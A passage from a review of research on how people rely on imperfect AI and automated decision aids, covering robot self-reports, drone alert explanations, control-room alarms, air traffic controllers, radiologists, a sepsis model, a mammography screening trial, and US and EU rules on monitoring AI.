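The bonus payments made aborting attractive. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Driving 30 squares by hand lost them as many points as aborting, and they also risked falling into an unseen crater. Letting the robot drive left them with more points on average than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%. Below 40%, aborting was sensible in the experiment, but it might not be if a rescue depended on the robot's arrival.

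To measure how people shared the driving, the researchers used:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6. Participants did more of the driving themselves when the phrase was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. The researchers report no significant differences among the three better phrases, so participants seem to have treated the five levels roughly as two.

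Participants tended to follow the phrase whether or not it was accurate. Those who received random reports could have learned from a few tasks that the phrases were worthless, but the results show little sign that they did. Even the computed reports may have been wrong for the erratic robots. The paper describes the 100 simulated runs as following the plan, and if every robot was simulated that way, the reports overestimated the robots that often ignored it.

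The computed reports didn't significantly raise people's ratings of the robot's capability or reliability, but whether the robot drove well had a large effect on both. This is reasonable, because people should pay attention when a robot accurately displays "bad", but they have no reason to trust its driving more.

There is still little evidence from human studies for the wider framework. Israelsen and colleagues cite several studies as evidence of its benefits, but the tests in their own paper are numerical. Conlon and colleagues note that a report made before departure can go out of date during a long task, and they propose that future robots update it along the way. The pilots with the icing aid already received updates of this kind.

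### Explaining drone alerts in a chat or on a dashboard

Operators may also want to question a system about its alerts. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some background in AI to review 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The program was right on 14 and wrong on six. A third of the participants saw only its verdicts. Another third had a dashboard that charted the measurements behind each verdict and showed how different measurements would change it. The rest could question a language model, Llama 3.1, that drew on the same analyses.

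| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the right answer when the program was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their right answer when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate overall but also much more likely to abandon a right answer. As with the used cars, the gain in accuracy depends on how often the program is right. A person who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, and the conversation group did almost no better. Average trust ratings were nearly the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversation (4.23), and did not reflect the difference in the third row.

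Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the program's verdict easier to accept without checking the data. But the reported tests compare all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. Some of the test statistics for reliance also look too large for 57 people, given how much the scores varied.

The researchers deliberately chose alerts on which the program's confidence didn't help predict whether it was right. This forced people to engage with the explanations, but it also removed the information that an error predictor would provide. The participants also reviewed the incidents afterwards, rather than while flying a drone. The results are therefore a warning about explanations in general, but they can't show how an operator would use a good estimate of error during an attack.

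### One more message in an alarm flood

A plant operator may have to deal with dozens of alarms at once. According to research that Spain reviews, false alarms mainly affect whether people respond when an alarm sounds, while missed faults affect whether they trust that nothing is wrong when it doesn't. A warning that the decision support may be wrong is one more message, and operators who have learned to ignore alarms may ignore it too.

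In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) created these conditions in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They split 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had the full set of alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third had that system plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI decision support. Only comparing the third and fourth groups can therefore isolate the effect of the AI.

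Each group faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third set off a flood of alarms and put the reactor at risk of overheating. The operator had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a colleague on site could repair the cooling system.

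The simulator recorded how long people took to switch a valve from automatic to manual, how many alarms they silenced or acknowledged, which procedures they opened, and whether the plant ended up safe, shut down or damaged. These measures can show whether people recover faster with AI support, but they don't distinguish between following right and wrong advice. The study is more relevant to predicting operators' errors than a model's. Amazu and colleagues used these records of operators' behaviour to predict who would fail to resolve an alarm, so that a control room could offer help in time.

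### Rare failures and long experience

Simulators are well suited to studying timing and workload. Researchers can stage the same emergency repeatedly, which no hospital or airline could do, and start the fault at the same second for every participant. They can then measure whether a new warning slows the response or worsens performance on another task. Bragg and colleagues describe a 24-pilot test of vibrating signals about ice, which checked whether the vibrations interfered with the cockpit's existing sounds and displays. They call the results promising.

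Simulated failures are much too common to be realistic, though. An aid that is wrong 30% of the time gives a pilot about eight pieces of bad advice in 28 approaches. If a real aid were wrong once in 1,000 encounters with ice, a pilot who met ice 100 times would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it fail. After years of good advice, a pilot might be at least as easy to mislead as the students who had seen a language model proved right four times in a row. The pilot might also fail to notice a drop in a confidence display that had hardly ever dropped before.

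Participants also expect trouble. Ice formed in 16 of the 20 approaches in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, so pilots had good reason to look for it. In a survey that Bragg and colleagues report, regional airline pilots said their worst real encounters with ice were sudden and the plane's performance deteriorated rapidly.

People's behaviour can change even within one session. Spain describes an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people screened 200 images of luggage with an automated adviser that was right 70% of the time. At first, people followed an adviser presented as an expert more than one presented as a novice. By the end, they followed the supposed novice more, apparently because they were less forgiving of an expert's mistakes. A session of 28 approaches can't show whether pilots would still look at a confidence display, or believe it, after several years of flying with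 one.

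## Surveys, interviews and working systems: what happens outside the laboratory

Air traffic controllers have used imperfect prediction tools for years, so their habits can provide evidence that a single simulator session can't. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers.

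### Controllers who know where their tools fail

Some of the controllers' tools predict which aircraft will come too close to each other. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool listed were never real, and that controllers had to get good at weeding these out. Another thought that 90% of what a tool did was right, and remembered the situations where it had caught them out. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but both could be right even about the same tool, because the first is a share of warnings and the second a share of everything the tool does.

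A follow-up by Procter and Rouncefield, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes how controllers decide whether to trust a tool. They recognise awkward cases from their own experience or from colleagues on the same shift, they know roughly how the tool works, and they compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

In effect, the controllers know how to predict their tools' errors. Procter and Rouncefield argue that this knowledge helps keep the work safe, and that a tool can therefore be useful without being perfect. This is plausible, but they didn't count how often controllers dismiss a warning that turns out to be real. Controllers also have radar, strict rules on the distance between aircraft, and colleagues who notice when they are busy, so observation alone can't show how much of the safety comes from knowing the tools' limits.

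### What seafarers and radiologists ask for

Seafarers have less experience with AI advice. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. About half of the 66 people who finished the online survey were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of two possible collisions and recommendations from a simulated assistant that was always right.

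Participants mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. They worried about faulty sensors, false GPS signals, extra alarms on the bridge, and junior officers who would stop judging traffic for themselves. An error predictor that receives the same false position as the assistant may also miss the error. The survey can't show whether seafarers would notice bad advice, because they never saw any.

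Radiologists' trust depends on the case and the product. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a survey sent to the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, to which 47 replied. About 53% of respondents would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 38% were uncertain. One respondent trusted AI on easy cases but not when the breast tissue was harder to assess. Another thought only a few products were good enough, and others wanted to test a product on their own images first.

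The survey also asked what information would help them decide how far to trust an assessment.

| Information | Radiologists it would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
|---|---|
| How the system continues to learn after installation | 83% |
| Which data the developer trained it on | 77% |
| What in the image caused the risk score | 74% |
| How people labelled the training data | 74% |
| What would have to differ for another score | 60% |
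| The underlying code or algorithms | 36% |

The survey shows that radiologists want more than a number and that code matters least to them. None of the survey's options is an estimate of the chance that a particular score is wrong, so it doesn't show how radiologists would rank one.

Two-thirds of the respondents thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Some respondents thought overconfidence in AI was mainly a risk for less experienced colleagues.

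For *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. All 18 named time as a key factor in whether they would use a tool, and 17 named accuracy and reliability. Half wanted transparency, which included knowing what might cause a tool to malfunction. Several compared this to MRI scanners, saying they understand enough of the physics to recognise a fault but couldn't build the machine.

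The radiologists' concern about time is a problem for any warning system. Three would accept some false alarms if these were quick to check and the tool found things a person might miss. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate program if it took eight or ten minutes per scan. A warning that is right one time in eight, as in the second column of the worked example, would have to be very quick to check.

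Staff also need an agreed way to respond to an error estimate. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI* (Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 studies of staff who used machine-learning tools at work. In several of them, staff received a risk score and didn't know what to do with it. One doctor learned that a patient had a raised risk of dying within a year but didn't know how to act on it. Users of a sepsis tool wondered whether a fall in the score from 25 to 20 meant the patient was improving. A "30% chance of error" would probably cause the same confusion unless the hospital had decided in advance which figures call for a second reading.

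The review also describes radiologists who were willing to spend extra time working out why a tool disagreed with them. Referring doctors at three Dutch hospitals, however, distrusted a program that estimates bone age so much that they repeated every analysis by hand. They had no way to tell which results needed repeating, and a good error predictor could have saved them much of the work.

### Pilots who won't judge the tool in an emergency

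The laboratory experiments mostly assume that a person should decide, case by case, whether to trust the advice. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots for about two hours each, and the pilots objected to this assumption. They discussed two mock-ups of a tool for choosing where to land when a passenger has a heart attack. One ranked the airports, while the other worked throughout the flight and only pointed out facts that needed attention, such as a storm on the route.

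The researchers asked what the pilots would do if the tool lacked important information, such as a new no-fly zone. Seven of the eight said they had to be able to rely on the tool and didn't want to wonder whether it was correct while making the decision. One said that otherwise "it occupies me more than making the decision myself". An earlier report on the project, *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), makes the stronger claim that pilots demand guaranteed trustworthiness.

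No tool can guarantee that, and the pilots knew it. Six said they would double-check the tool's output, and five said they would decide for themselves first and then compare. Zhang and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by saying that pilots want to fit the tool into their own way of working rather than supervise it.

This seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, in which pilots with a live confidence display stalled less often. But the icing pilots used their display, while the interviewed pilots only imagined using a mock-up, and people can be wrong about what would help them. The icing pilots also only had to read a figure, whereas the interviewed pilots rejected having to work out the tool's reliability themselves. Some of the interviewed pilots did want signs of reliability, such as whether the weather data was new or half a day old.

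The question of whether ice is on the wing or the tail has a correct answer, but *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a later study of the same kind of tool, points out that most diversion decisions have no inherent right or wrong answer. The study therefore used a focus group of four pilots to find out what pilots would choose in each scenario, and why. Without correct answers, nobody can train an error predictor on past mistakes or check its calibration. The predictor could still predict errors in the facts behind a recommendation, such as a wrong forecast or a closed runway.

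### Learning the failures in advance

Learning in advance where a tool fails would meet the pilots' objection, because they would then need little time during an emergency. Four of the eight pilots said they would need to become familiar with the tool during normal flights, and four mentioned that airlines would train them to use it. One had experienced only four or five diversions in twelve years, so a tool that appeared only in emergencies would remain unfamiliar.

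The controllers show that this can work under good conditions. They use their tools every day, discuss them with colleagues, and can often see soon afterwards whether a predicted conflict was real. Radiologists seldom get such feedback, so the hospital would have to collect the tool's failures and teach radiologists about them.

Experiments on teaching people about an AI's failures give only modest support. Descriptions of an AI's weaknesses helped Cabrera and colleagues' participants with woodpeckers but not with fake reviews, and Ewals and colleagues couldn't test whether a tutorial was better than no tutorial. Advance knowledge helps only with patterns that a person can recognise, so it doesn't help with a bleed that nobody has noticed. A product update can also make the lesson out of date.

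A live warning can draw on details that a person can't see or remember, so it is better suited to errors that people haven't been taught to expect. It would be reasonable to teach the common failures and save live warnings for the rest, each with a short reason that refers back to the training. Procter and Rouncefield also want both training on the strengths and limits of future AI agents and displays that help controllers adjust their trust in real time. But none of these studies compares the two approaches directly, so the case for combining them rests on their different weaknesses.

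### How hospitals check a closed product

A hospital has to find a product's failures before it can teach people about them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal comments from users, audits of old cases and reports of harm. Hospitals have published little about their experience of monitoring, even for software they own. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed itself, and note that few such reports exist.

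The main obstacle is obtaining correct answers to compare with the model's outputs. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, say that reviewing enough cases by hand takes too much time, and that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work. They tried to get the answers from existing radiology reports instead. Viz.ai's haemorrhage program had processed 29,766 head scans at 14 hospitals, and the researchers had nine language models read the conclusion of each scan's report to determine whether the radiologist had found a bleed.

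Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models' consensus disagreed with the program. In 14% of these, they couldn't tell from the conclusion whether there was a bleed, for instance because it said only "no change". On the rest, the best language model recognised 85% of the reports of a bleed and 72% of those without one. It would probably do better on ordinary reports, since most of these were difficult. The models often mistook swelling or bruising of the scalp for bleeding inside the skull.

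The radiologists had also seen the program's result before writing their reports. If a mistaken "no" led a radiologist to overlook a bleed, the report would agree with the program and the error would go undetected. The method therefore tends to miss the errors that do the most harm, and better language models wouldn't fix this.

Flanders and colleagues describe a larger project that used GPT-4o to read reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices. People reviewed the images and reports for 200 scans that the haemorrhage program had marked positive. Such a sample can be used to estimate how often a positive result is wrong, but it contains no missed bleeds because the program marked every scan in it positive.

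Even with perfect labels, a hospital has to wait for enough cases to detect a decline in a program's performance. Suppose the program's sensitivity falls from 84% to 74%. The hospital needs about 120 confirmed bleeds to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. If 6.7% of emergency patients who have a head scan have a bleed, that takes about 1,800 scans, or three months at 20 scans a day. Detecting a decline for one type of bleed would take much longer.

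Hospitals can notice some changes sooner by watching the outputs alone. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to borrow control limits from manufacturing. If a program normally returns "yes" for 50 of 1,000 scans a month, chance alone will rarely take the number below 29 or above 71. A month with 90 would be a reason to investigate, and a new scanner might be the cause. But the count would stay at 50 if the program missed ten more bleeds and raised ten more false alarms.

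An AI's errors are harder to check for if no radiologist reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should still read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labels normal, because people rarely report harm from medical devices.

All of these checks assess a product over many cases. None of these accounts describes a hospital where clinicians in routine care see a separate estimate of whether a particular output of a closed product is wrong. Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model is meant to provide such estimates, but Stanford HAI's May 2026 brief reports results only from stored scans.

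### A sepsis score with too many alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a hospital can learn from a model's outputs before reviewing any cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patient had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, but the score reached the alert level in 6,971.

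Those two totals are enough to calculate that at least 4,419 of the alerts (63%) would have been false even if the model had detected every case of sepsis. A hospital that knows roughly how many sepsis patients it usually has could do this calculation within weeks, without opening a patient's record or knowing how the model works.

The real figure was worse, at 88% false alerts, because only 843 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Finding the cases the model missed did require a diagnosis for each patient. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while the developer had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

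The timing of alerts can be another warning sign. In one of the studies that Ayorinde and colleagues review, a user complained that a sepsis tool sold as predictive sent its alert when the patient already met the criteria for severe sepsis. This is one person's account of an unnamed product, so it isn't further evidence about Epic's model. A hospital could check for late alerts by comparing the time of each alert with the patient's earlier measurements.

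A case-by-case error predictor would have been a poor remedy in Michigan. A well-calibrated one would have marked most alerts as probably false, so staff would have received the alerts along with warnings to ignore most of them. When a model is this inaccurate, the hospital needs to change the alert threshold or stop using the model.

### Risk scores that decide who reads a mammogram

The best evidence of benefit from a working system comes from a Swedish trial that used a score to allocate radiologists' time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned half the women to this procedure and half to screening with Transpara, a commercial program.

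Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without the program's marks and then with marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

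| | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings per woman (first 80,000 women) | 1.16 | 2.08 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no more false alarms. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers, and narrowly did so, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

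In earlier studies on stored cases, the group with a score of 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. More than half of the cancers that appeared between screenings would therefore go to a single radiologist, with a score that suggests lower risk. These cases resemble the silent failures of an error predictor, although in the trial a person still read every image.

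The score also differs from an error prediction because it estimates the chance of cancer, not the chance that the program is wrong. The trial had no group that saw the marks without the scores, or that had the routing without either, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the routing, the marks or the instruction to call women back. It also didn't test whether explaining the score would have helped or harmed. The trial does support using a validated score to decide who looks at a case. This also avoids the pilots' objection, because the radiologist doesn't have to decide whether a second reading is needed.

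### What US and EU rules require

US rules focus on manufacturers and on harm that has already happened. Since the 1990s, hospitals have had to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, so if a radiologist catches a bleed that the software missed, the FDA may never hear of it. Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to collect feedback on their devices after sale.

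Stanford HAI says regulators now favour overseeing a product throughout its life, but that few guidelines cover showing a model's confidence in real time. It proposes that policymakers consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible as a condition of deployment. It also suggests that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI. The United States has no general federal law on human oversight of AI.

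In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to gather data on their products' performance in use since May 26, 2021. The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them. Article 72 requires developers to monitor the systems' performance after sale.

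These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as helping to run critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act will require overseers to understand a system's limits, which is close to what the air traffic controllers already do, but it doesn't explicitly require an estimate of error for each output.
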